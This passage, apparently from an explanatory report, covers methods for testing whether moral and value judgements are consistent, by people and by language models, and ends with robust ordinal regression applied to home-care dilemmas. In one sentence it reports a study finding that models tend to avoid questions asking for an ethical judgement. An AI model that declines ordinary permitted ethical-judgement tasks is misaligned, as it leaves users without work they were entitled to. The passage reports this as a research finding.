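The additive model may also be too simple. Suppose the step from +1 to +2 on safety counts for 1, while every lower step counts for 3. Then the loss of safety in J5 counts for 7 instead of 9, and weights of 5 on autonomy and 2.5 on privacy fit all five judgements, as long as the gain in J3 comes lower on the scale. Single judgements can also look inconsistent when people care about the whole pattern of decisions, such as whether visits are shared fairly between Ann and Ben.

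Rechecking the scores is the easiest of these repairs, and it is safest if the person doing it does not know which score change would remove the contradiction.

### Changing the amounts at stake

Economists have a more general test, which does not assume a weighted sum. Suppose a care worker has 12 staff hours a week for one client and divides them between safety checks and accompanied outings. In the first week, a check takes one hour and an outing takes two. In the second week, a check takes two hours, and an outing takes only one because a volunteer is helping. The care worker chooses plan X in the first week and plan Y in the second.

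| Plan | Hours needed in week 1 | Hours needed in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 2 checks, 5 outings | 12 (chosen) | 9 |
| Y: 5 checks, 2 outings | 9 | 12 (chosen) |

In the first week, the care worker chose plan X even though plan Y would have left three hours for extra checks or outings, which showed that they valued X more than Y. In the second week, they chose Y even though X would have left three hours over, which showed the opposite. These choices are inconsistent if the care worker's values stayed the same and they think more of each good is better. Each week, they chose more of whichever activity took longer that week. Choosing eight checks and two outings in the first week, then two checks and eight outings in the second, would have been consistent, because neither plan would have fit into the hours available in the other week.

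The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this idea to any number of choices. A chosen plan counts as at least as good as every plan that would have cost the same, and as better than every plan that would have cost less. GARP rules out any chain of these comparisons that leads from a plan back to itself and contains at least one "better". If a person's choices satisfy GARP, some function reproduces all of them. Under that function, more of each good is better, and a mix of two plans is never worse than both.

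A weighted sum is the special case in which one unit of safety always trades for the same amount of autonomy. Maximising it means spending all 12 hours on checks or all 12 on outings, except when the two are exactly tied. Someone who sensibly prefers a mixture will therefore fail the check for weights but can still satisfy GARP, and their judgements need a richer model rather than correction.

### People who compromise in a war dilemma

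Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied this test to moral judgements. Their 1,745 US participants imagined a war that country A is certain to win. Bombing civilians in country B would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers die without bombing, and killing 4 million civilians saves all of them. Participants could choose no bombing, the full bombing or one of three options in between. Each person judged 21 such scenarios, in which the number of soldiers at risk ran from 2 to 7 million and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then judged all 21 again in a version where either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

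Guzmán and colleagues illustrate a violation with three of the scenarios. The numbers are millions of civilians spared and millions of soldiers saved.

| Chosen | Available but rejected |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 7 |
| 0 and 7 | 2 and 3 |

The option rejected in the first row is better than the one chosen in the second, since it spares as many civilians and saves a million more soldiers. Likewise, the option rejected in the last row is better than the one chosen in the first. So the comparisons form a circle, much like J1, J3 and J5. Guzmán and colleagues count every contradictory pair of options in such a circle, and this one alone produces 15 violations.

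Most participants made no inconsistent judgements. The table shows the results for the basic version, in which neither the soldiers nor the civilians wanted the war, alongside those for three kinds of simulated participants.

| Who answered | Made no violations | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who made any compromises | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random mistake | 39% | 1 |
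| Simulated: each answer copied from a randomly chosen participant | about 0% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 61 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants made no violations. Among people who compromised, 58% to 64% made none across the three versions. The figures for this group are more informative, because anyone who always picks the same extreme satisfies GARP automatically. As a group, the simulated participants with copied answers respond to the number of soldiers saved just as real people do, but each one mixes different people's priorities, so their choices are almost as inconsistent as random ones.

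Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has a system that weighs moral values against each other and picks the option that is most right. They argue that deliberate reasoning could not produce these results, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between options. But satisfying GARP shows only that someone's answers are consistent, not how they reached them, and simpler rules can satisfy it too. One such rule is to always pick the middle option on the list, or the one that saves more soldiers when there is no exact middle. This rule produces no violations across all 21 scenarios, and it requires neither weighing nor memory. It cannot explain most of the compromises, however, since people who made any chose an intermediate option only 58% of the time when one was available.

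The change of version matters more for fitting weights. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answers, with weights on civilians' and soldiers' lives that add up to 1. The weight on civilians was 0.61 in the basic version, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Between versions, 78% of participants changed at least some answers. Of these, 63% to 72% made no violations in each version, and 49% made none in either of the two versions they judged. If an analyst pooled both sets of answers without recording who had wanted the war, many of these participants could look inconsistent when they had only responded to a fact they thought morally relevant.

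### The dispute with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to this theory, people object to harming the innocent because of an alarm-like emotional response, while slower reasoning leads them to favour saving the most lives. Cushman and Greene had suggested that people cannot weigh this response against other values, although they called the idea speculative and asked for a test. Guzmán and colleagues inferred that, if this were true, people would switch between extremes and never compromise.

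Greene (2023) objected in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* that the theory does not rule out compromise judgements. His critics report that he also said the theory allows for people responding to how many lives an action would save, and that he pointed to earlier work on how the brain integrates emotional and utilitarian assessments.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) write that this misses their central point, that the compromises satisfied GARP. Responding to the number of lives saved is not enough to satisfy GARP, as the simulated participants with copied answers show. They add that the work Greene cited tested how acceptable people find extreme actions and describes no process that would lead to consistent compromises.

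The reply is right that the theory, as described, gives no reason to expect consistent compromises. But Cosmides and colleagues are wrong to conclude that no version of the theory could produce them, since even the middle-option rule does. Neither side disputes that many people will give up part of one moral value for part of another, which is the important result for learning trade-offs. A model that allows only absolute prohibitions would misdescribe these people.

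### Asking the same question again

Guzmán and colleagues' participants answered everything in about 15 minutes, so their answers might have been less consistent if they had been asked again a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them. The researchers recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for the other, but the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the requested answers.

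Stability is the percentage of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a pair, so it cannot fall below 50%. In the second experiment, average stability was 99% or higher for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for the three controversial ones. The first experiment had only one truly controversial pair, with a stability of 90%. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. People varied widely, and only 5 of the 52 participants in the second experiment never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. For comparison, Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgement.

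Despite a stability of 86%, these people would answer a controversial question differently roughly one time in five if a researcher asked it twice. In most studies of moral preferences, researchers ask each question only once, so they cannot tell which answers would have changed. This instability also limits how accurately even a perfect model could predict a person's next answer.

The best predictor of whether someone would waver over a pair was how close the two patients were in a weighted sum fitted to that person's answers. This evidence is partly circular, because the fit included the answers to the repeated pairs, and wavering over a pair pulls the fitted weights towards a tie on it. The response times do not have this problem, and they also suggest that people waver when a decision is hard. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7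 seconds instead of 9.1 for one pair, so carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. The number of differences between the patients does not alone explain the wavering either, since one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on all five features and still had a stability of 99%.

The close cases that active learning selects are therefore the ones whose answers are most likely to be different next week. Repeating them is still useful, because it helps estimate k, the steepness of the logistic model. If the care worker gives the same answer 86% of the time to a dilemma whose weighted sum is 0.3, k is about 6.

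### Does the whole model change?

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated person who follows a fixed rule perfectly | 88% | 89% |

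Models fitted to the answers of a simulated, perfectly consistent person still disagree on 11% or 12% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule. For real people, the disagreement is about 8 percentage points higher, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that participants change how they decide from one session to the next. They may be right, but the simulated person never made a mistake, and someone with fixed weights who answers close calls inconsistently would also produce models that agree less. A fairer comparison would have the simulated person change answers as often as real participants do.

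Models of the same person from different days agreed with each other only about six points more than models of different people did. But this comparison understates how consistent people are. The models of different people used each person's answers from all sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each and were therefore much noisier.

People's judgements can depend on how researchers ask as well as on the day they ask. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people in all and found that changing how they asked could reverse which of two actions people judged more moral. People who answer one kind of question consistently may therefore still give different answers to another kind.

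### Rankings that vary but never run in circles

Unstable answers make it harder to test whether people's judgements are consistent with each other. A basic requirement is transitivity, which means that someone who thinks A is better than B, and B is better than C, should also think A is better than C. Someone who gives the first two answers but then says C is better than A might only have made a slip, so researchers have to repeat the questions and decide what pattern of answers would count as a real violation.

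There are two common ways to check whether a person's judgements are consistent. One assumes that the person has a single ranking and sometimes makes errors, but chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time. The other assumes that the ranking itself varies but is transitive at any moment. Suppose a care worker ranks three care plans A, B, C on some days, B, C, A on others and C, A, B on the rest, with each ranking equally common. Over many days, the care worker will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A single ranking with occasional errors cannot produce this cycle, even though the care worker's ranking was transitive every day.

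In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for classifying people as intransitive using a numerical index that did not come from any model of choice. They reclassified the participants using the two approaches above.

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* later applied the same approaches to morality. All 28 people's answers were compatible with both a single ranking plus random errors and rankings that vary. The single-ranking model did poorly when it allowed only low error rates, and a statistical comparison of the models favoured rankings that vary. This is a modest result from a small sample, but it suggests that a value model should perhaps give each person a range of weights instead of one fixed set with random errors added.

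*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* found a similar pattern outside morality. People with damage to part of the frontal lobe chose repeatedly between artworks, brands and gambles. Their choices varied, but a model of transitive choice fitted every patient. So a person can fail the check for repeated answers without having contradictory preferences.

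### What an inconsistency may mean

Suppose the home-care service asks the care worker J1, J3 and J5 several more times over the next month. If the care worker nearly always refuses to switch off the sensors, the original answer to J5 was probably a slip, and the service can replace it with the usual one. If the answers to J5 keep changing, it is better to keep them all so that the logistic model treats the case as a close call. Boerstler and colleagues point out that changing answers can be part of a stable strategy, because someone who is indifferent can pick either option, though the people affected by the decision are unlikely to be indifferent.

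If a care worker has changed their mind, the answers before a certain date will fit together, and so will the answers after it, but the two groups will conflict. The change might follow a shock, such as a client falling one night after the service had switched off the sensors. A model fitted to both periods would describe a set of views the care worker never held at any one time. It makes sense to use the later answers if the care worker still stands by them after the shock has passed.

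If the care worker gives the same three answers every time, noise does not explain them. The service should then ask why the care worker gave each answer, because they may be responding to something that nobody scored, such as the humiliation of being watched. The service can test that explanation with new dilemmas that include the suspected value.

Finally, the care worker may be unable to decide because the conflict has no answer. Philosophers distinguish this from a tie by making one option slightly better. If leaving the sensors on and switching them off were exactly equal, a small gain in safety, such as the client agreeing to wear an alarm pendant in the afternoons, should make switching them off the better option. If the care worker still cannot choose, the options were probably not equal, and no exact weights describe the care worker's comparison. The service should then record the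 case as undecided, even if a forced choice would have produced an answer.

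## Checking whether a language model's value choices are consistent

A language model can answer the care worker's dilemmas in seconds, and a researcher can repeat a question thousands of times without fatigue or memory affecting its answers. A home-care service might have the model judge dilemmas in place of care workers and fit weights to its answers, which costs far less than recruiting people. Contradictory answers would then distort the weights, as J5 did. The service might instead skip the fitting and let the model decide what the assistant does, making the language model itself the learned value model. Contradictory answers would then affect clients directly, because two people in the same situation may get different treatment if the software lists the options in a different order.

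### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues present the best-known evidence that language models have consistent preferences. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders, asked each question ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

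They then gave every outcome a utility, a number representing how strongly the language model favours it. They assumed that the utility of outcome x varies randomly around an average μₓ with variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μₓ - μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function much like the logistic. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x 84% of the time.

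The fitted utilities predicted choices held back from the fitting, and predicted them more accurately for models that scored higher on a broad knowledge test. More capable models were also more decisive, and their choices formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages or embedded them in long software logs.

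These results are good evidence that the choices were not random. But the method gives each outcome its own number without accounting for what the outcomes have in common, so it cannot predict how a model would judge a slightly worse fall or a slightly stronger objection. The outcomes in the held-out pairs also appeared in other pairs used for fitting. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The fit also depends on how the researchers treated the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret "always A" as indifference, and average the two orders to get 50%. Averaging improved the predictions for many models.

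Averaging over the two orders works well if a model has a fixed bias towards the first option. Suppose the weights slightly favour calling the nurse, with a weighted sum D of 0.1 and k = 5. An unbiased model would then choose the call 62% of the time. A bias that adds 1 to kD when the call comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second changes this to 82% and 38% respectively. The average is 60%, close to the unbiased figure. But an assistant that asks only once will usually call the nurse if the call comes first and usually leave the client alone if it comes second.

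### Improving one option in seven steps

If a model prefers a sensor that catches half of all falls to a better lock on the medicine cabinet, it should also prefer a sensor that catches three quarters of them. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (June 2026) tested this kind of consistency in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property. Human reviewers flagged faulty sets of versions for revision, and the researchers then kept the 100 sets whose intended order GPT-5.5 confirmed.

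They compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. Each combination of a ladder and a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell for the six models tested both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, a model works through the question in writing before it answers.

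| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both conditions, so larger models were not reliably better. Reasoning greatly improved the GPT-5.4 family's results, made little difference to Nemotron's, and lowered GLM's.

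When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time, so the models had not simply misread the ladders. In the sensor example, such a model prefers the better sensor to the worse one, yet may choose the worse sensor over the lock more often than it chooses the better sensor over the lock.

The test is strict, because one lost trial out of 20 can make a curve fail. If the six steps of a curve were independent, GPT-5.4's pass rate of 41.3% would mean its win rate fell at about 14% of steps. Most curves still rose overall, and the best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation on average.

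The test is also lenient because a completely flat curve passes. A flat curve can be reasonable, since even the best sensor may lose to something far more important, but it is no evidence of consistency. Similarly, people who always chose the same extreme in the war dilemma satisfied GARP automatically. This matters for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate with reasoning but also the lowest share of curves with a detectable trend (58%). In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but lowered that share, so some of the apparent improvement may come from flatter curves. Opus also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

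Other evidence does support a link between consistency and capability. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. More capable models produced fewer cycles and had stronger preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with other outcomes and older models.

This result is compatible with the ladder test. Wang and colleagues compared models of very different ability and looked for cycles among varied tasks, whereas the GPT-5.4 comparison uses three sizes of one model and small changes to one outcome. Wang and colleagues also found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement, which matters to anyone who wants to use language models as judges.

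### Ranking seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues tested moral conflicts more directly by asking five models which of two short scenes was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity), which gives 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six groups of scenes, from most to least severe, and presented every pair in both orders. Each model therefore produced 12 sets of 21 choices, or 60 sets in all.

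The researchers read the probability the model gave to each answer rather than repeating each question. They then checked each set of probabilities against three requirements.

| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with the likelier answer in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking agrees with every answer, and each has a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 |

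GPT-5.2 did best. It met the first requirement in 10 of its 12 sets and accounted for six of the eight decisive ones.

The first result would rarely arise by chance, because random answers to 21 pairs would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 sets. But a ranking can also have a cause unrelated to morality. If the pairs followed a fixed list of principles, a model that always answered "Situation 1" would produce a perfect ranking in the order of the list, and swapping the scenes in each pair would reverse it.

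Swapping the scenes is therefore an essential check, and most models did badly on it. The swap changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of scenes, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physically harming someone as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six groups, DeepSeek V3.2 for one, and the other three models for none.

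### What averaging can hide

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages gave four of the five models a clear ranking. All four rankings had physical care first and loyalty last, as did those of most people in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets.

For example, suppose we give a model two sets of questions about safety, autonomy and privacy. In each question, the model chooses the worse of two violations.

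| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety worse than autonomy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Autonomy worse than privacy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Safety worse than privacy | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Result | A cycle | Autonomy, safety, privacy | Safety, autonomy, privacy |

The average ranks safety first, although the model did not rank it first in either set. A service given only the average would mispredict the model's answer to at least one question in each set.

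Some of the variation between sets may be legitimate, since different scenes can call for different priorities. People had also rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty in every group, which may explain why physical care came first and loyalty last. Neither point justifies a different answer when the same two scenes swap places.

Wasson and colleagues queried the models between January and April 2026. They switched reasoning off because they needed the probability of the answer's first word. Reasoning might have improved the results, as it did for GPT-5.4 in the ladder test.

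A model's answers might also conflict because it switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this idea on seven models whose parameters are public. In one of the four tasks, which used characters from the Moral Machine, GPT-OSS 20B would, for example, sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, one ranking with independent random errors could not explain the answers, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order fixed.

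A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ranking did. This doesn't by itself show that the models hold several sets of values, because four of the seven models also needed more than one ranking for the populations of US cities, which have only one right order. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in another, which looks like confusion. On the Moral Machine task, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking.

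Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of 60 sets, fewer than a single ranking did. This apparent contradiction arises because their test for mixtures is very demanding. If a model always chooses A over B and B over C, every ranking in the mixture must put A above C, so even a small chance of choosing C over A counts as a failure. A mixture can fail this test and still predict the model's choices better than any single ranking.

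### Preferences that do not work as incentives

If a language model cared about the outcomes it ranks highly, it might try harder when its work could bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among four kinds of outcome: policies, saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, and saving animals of different species. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

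The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the resulting texts without seeing which outcome was at stake.

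The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did reasoning, which the researchers tried on the essays.

The test could detect differences in quality. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its texts won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Offering to fund something harmful made the writing worse, so the model did not ignore the outcomes.

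Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model. Their conclusion seems right about the effort a model puts into writing, but whether the model chooses consistently is a separate question. A judge can rank two outcomes reliably without writing a better essay for the sake of either. For a home-care service, the main lesson is not to use a model's stated preferences in one kind of task to predict what it will do in another.

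### Judgements made on someone's behalf

An assistant often has to work out what its user would want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues gave six models descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They asked the models how much the person would pay for a single item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

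A model's estimates of what someone would pay for each of two options should agree with its estimate of the price change that would make them equally good. Suppose a model says that someone would pay $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the flights cost $300 and $380. The first flight leaves the person $100 better off and the second only $70, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally good. If the model instead says that the flights would be equally good if the second cost $20 more, its two answers favour different flights.

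Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. Depending on the model, the two methods gave reliably different results in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons. The methods clearly favoured different offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, from one of 48 for GPT-5.5 to six of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers also looked for the dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers together. For flights and apartments, the remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price, which may be tolerable. For hotels it was 18.9% to 44.9%. This comparison is approximate because the hotel questions had a different design.

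The study included no human answers, so it cannot show which of a model's two answers is closer to what the person wants. People answer differently depending on the kind of question, and might have done no better than the model. But a service that uses a model to estimate a client's wishes should at least ask the model in two ways and check with the client when the answers favour different options.

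Putting the trade-off into numbers does not entirely remove the problem. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investments with stated expected returns and risks. The models almost never chose in cycles or picked an investment that was worse on both counts. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The logistic method estimates weights from the strength of preferences, so these irrelevant changes could alter the weights even if the model's ranking stayed the same.

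### How accurate predictions and failed tests can both be true

Suppose a model ranks 100 outcomes and follows that ranking whenever two outcomes are at least ten places apart, but chooses at random when they are closer. Only 855 of the 4,950 possible pairs are that close, so the ranking still predicts about 91% of the model's choices.

Cycles would also be rare. They could occur only where the middle of three outcomes is less than ten places from each of the other two, which is true of about 4.5% of triples. A quarter of those would form a cycle, or about 1.1% of all triples. By this measure, the model would look almost as consistent as the largest ones that Mazeika and colleagues tested, even though it would not choose consistently between any two outcomes less than ten places apart.

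The options in a dilemma are often nearly balanced. The ladder test compares versions of an outcome that differ only slightly, and Wasson and colleagues grouped scenes of similar severity. These tests therefore focus on close cases, where a model can be unreliable without much effect on its overall accuracy. They also require many answers to be consistent with each other. If a model gets each step of a six-step ladder right 92% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get all six right only about 61% of the time.

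Ajayi and colleagues found that a language model's choices were easy to predict but not very consistent. They fitted a simple model that used only an outcome's position on the ladder and the statement it was compared with. Given one trial in which the language model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it did not, the simple model assigned a higher probability of that choice to the first trial 91.8% of the time on average. With the ladder positions shuffled, this figure was still 66.4%, because some comparison statements were easier to beat than others. However, only 59.5% of curves never fell.

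Held-out choices usually also share the wording of the choices used for fitting, and researchers average both sets over the same two orders of the options. A model that responds to the wording instead of the values at stake can therefore be highly predictable until someone rewords the question. To find such problems, researchers have to change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, or something that should have a known effect, such as how many falls a sensor catches.

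If the home-care service wants a language model to judge its dilemmas, it should present each dilemma with the options in both orders and check each set of answers for contradictions before averaging them. It should also vary the amounts at stake, especially when the model seems nearly undecided. If the model's answer changes with the order, the service can record the dilemma as undecided and give it to a care worker.

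## Working out which new cases the judgements settle

Once a service has a consistent set of judgements, its operators will want to apply them to cases nobody has judged. The judgements settle only some of these cases, but a fitted model gives an answer for all of them.

### Two new cases

Suppose a client has twice fallen on the way to the bathroom at night. The assistant could switch on a bedroom microphone and talk to the client whenever it hears them get up. This gains two units of safety and loses one unit each of autonomy and privacy, so this case, N1, has the difference vector (2, -1, -1). N2 is the same except that the client takes blood thinners, which make a fall far more dangerous. This raises the gain in safety to three units, so the vector is (3, -1, -1).

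The compatible weights are all the weights that reproduce the care worker's judgements J1 to J4. They include the safety-leaning weights (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the autonomy-leaning weights (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) used earlier. On N1, the weighted sum is 0.20 with the first set and -0.10 with the second, so the two sets give opposite verdicts and N1 is an open case. This is an example of underdetermination, in which value models that fit the same judgements give different verdicts on a new case. On N2, the sums are 0.60 and 0.20, so both sets favour the microphone. N2 is a settled case because all compatible weights give that verdict.

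To confirm that, we only need to check the corners of the four-sided region formed by the compatible weights, because a weighted sum always takes its lowest and highest values there.

| Corner (safety, autonomy, privacy) | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.29, 0.57, 0.14 | -0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | -0.25 | 0 |

Each corner leaves two of the judgements tied, so the corner itself is not compatible, but there are compatible weights arbitrarily close to it. N2 is therefore always positive, though sometimes only slightly.

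The logistic model's probabilities don't show this difference. Its best-fitting weights, with k = 5, give the microphone a probability of 63% in N1 and 92% in N2. Someone reading these figures would think that the care worker leans slightly towards the microphone in N1, but the judgements are compatible with a clear view for or against it.

Counting how many of the compatible weights favour the microphone in N1 doesn't help much either. The figure is 69% if we treat all sets of compatible weights that add up to 1 as equally likely, but 50% if we fix the weight on safety at 1 and treat all compatible values of the other two as equally likely. The judgements don't determine which way of counting is right.

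### Adding up judgements

The judgements settle N2 because its vector is J1 plus J3. Any weights that give J1 and J3 positive weighted sums must also give N2 a positive weighted sum.

More generally, a case is settled if its difference vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of judged vectors, plus a vector with no negative entry. A judgement can therefore count twice, or by half. The extra vector cannot reverse the verdict, because it only adds gains and no weight is negative. For example, (3, 0, -1) is settled because it equals J1 plus J3 plus one more unit of autonomy. Letting a client leave a location tracker at home on a short walk has the vector (-1, 1, 1). This case is also settled, because its vector is half of J2 plus half of J4.

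Conversely, if no such combination exists, some weights fit all the judgements and give the opposite answer on the new case. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. A computer can therefore always find either the combination or a counterexample. For N1, the autonomy-leaning weights are the counterexample. The judgements might still settle a case the other way, so one has to run the test on the reversed vector too before calling the case open.

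*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) uses the lemma in this way. The paper states the result for judgements that one option is at least as good as another, but it carries over to strict preferences if the combination includes at least one judgement. The paper also shows that whole-number weights are enough if the new case can be counted more than once. For example, counting the tracker case twice equals J2 plus J4.

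Their example of choosing an office shows how hard a settled case can be to spot. The first office has a 45-minute commute, no gym, 450 square metres and a cost of 5,000. The second has a 15-minute commute, a gym, 180 square metres and a cost of 12,500. The person choosing has compared only other offices, and those comparisons show three things:

- A low cost counts for more than a gym and space together.
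- A gym and space together count for more than a short commute.
- A short commute and space together count for more than a gym and a low cost.

The first two comparisons imply that a low cost counts for more than a short commute. Given that, the third can hold only if space counts for more than a gym. The first office must therefore be better overall, since it is better on cost and space and worse on commute and gym. Adding the first two comparisons twice each and the third once gives this result.

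### Necessary and possible preferences

Decision analysts call this approach robust ordinal regression. Its best-known version comes from *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008). Earlier methods picked one value function from the many that fit a person's comparisons. Greco and colleagues thought this choice was arbitrary, so they kept every compatible function. One option is necessarily preferred to another if it scores at least as well under all of these functions, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one. Calculating the smallest and largest possible difference between the two options' values shows which holds. In N1 the difference runs from -0.25 to 0.50, so each choice is possibly preferred to the other and neither is necessarily preferred.

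Before anyone judges a case, the only necessary preferences are those for options that are at least as good on every dimension. Each judgement that does not already follow from earlier ones adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones. For example, there are 36 dilemmas in which the options differ by at most two whole units on each of the three values, counting a case and its reverse as one. The care worker's judgements on four of these settle 18 of the other 32 and leave 14 open.

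A settled case is only as secure as the judgements it depends on. Greco and colleagues let people give their comparisons different levels of confidence, and each necessary preference takes the confidence level of the least certain comparison it needs. If the care worker is sure of J1 but has doubts about J3, the conclusion about N2 is as doubtful as J3. This precaution is sensible because people often change their answers to close cases, and J3 is fairly close on most compatible weights.

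Which cases are settled also depends on the kind of value model. Greco and colleagues assume only that more is never worse, not that every step on a scale is worth the same. Suppose safety rose from -1 to +1 in J1 and from -1 to 0 in J3, and would rise from -1 to +2 in N2. J1 and J3 add up to N2 only if a unit of safety counts the same everywhere on the scale. If the step from +1 to +2 is worth almost nothing, N2 is hardly better than N1, and N2 becomes open.

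The same holds for models in which values interact. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) points out that when a simpler and a richer model can both fit the data, the simpler one gives every prediction the richer one gives, and possibly more. The paper counts the extra predictions in the simpler model's favour, but they come from the assumption of simplicity, which the person never endorsed. An analyst who wants to rely on a settled case should check whether it stays settled without the assumption of equal steps.

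### Choosing the next question

Active learning usually picks questions that narrow the range of possible weights. When a service's likely cases are already known, the service can instead pick the question that settles the most of them.

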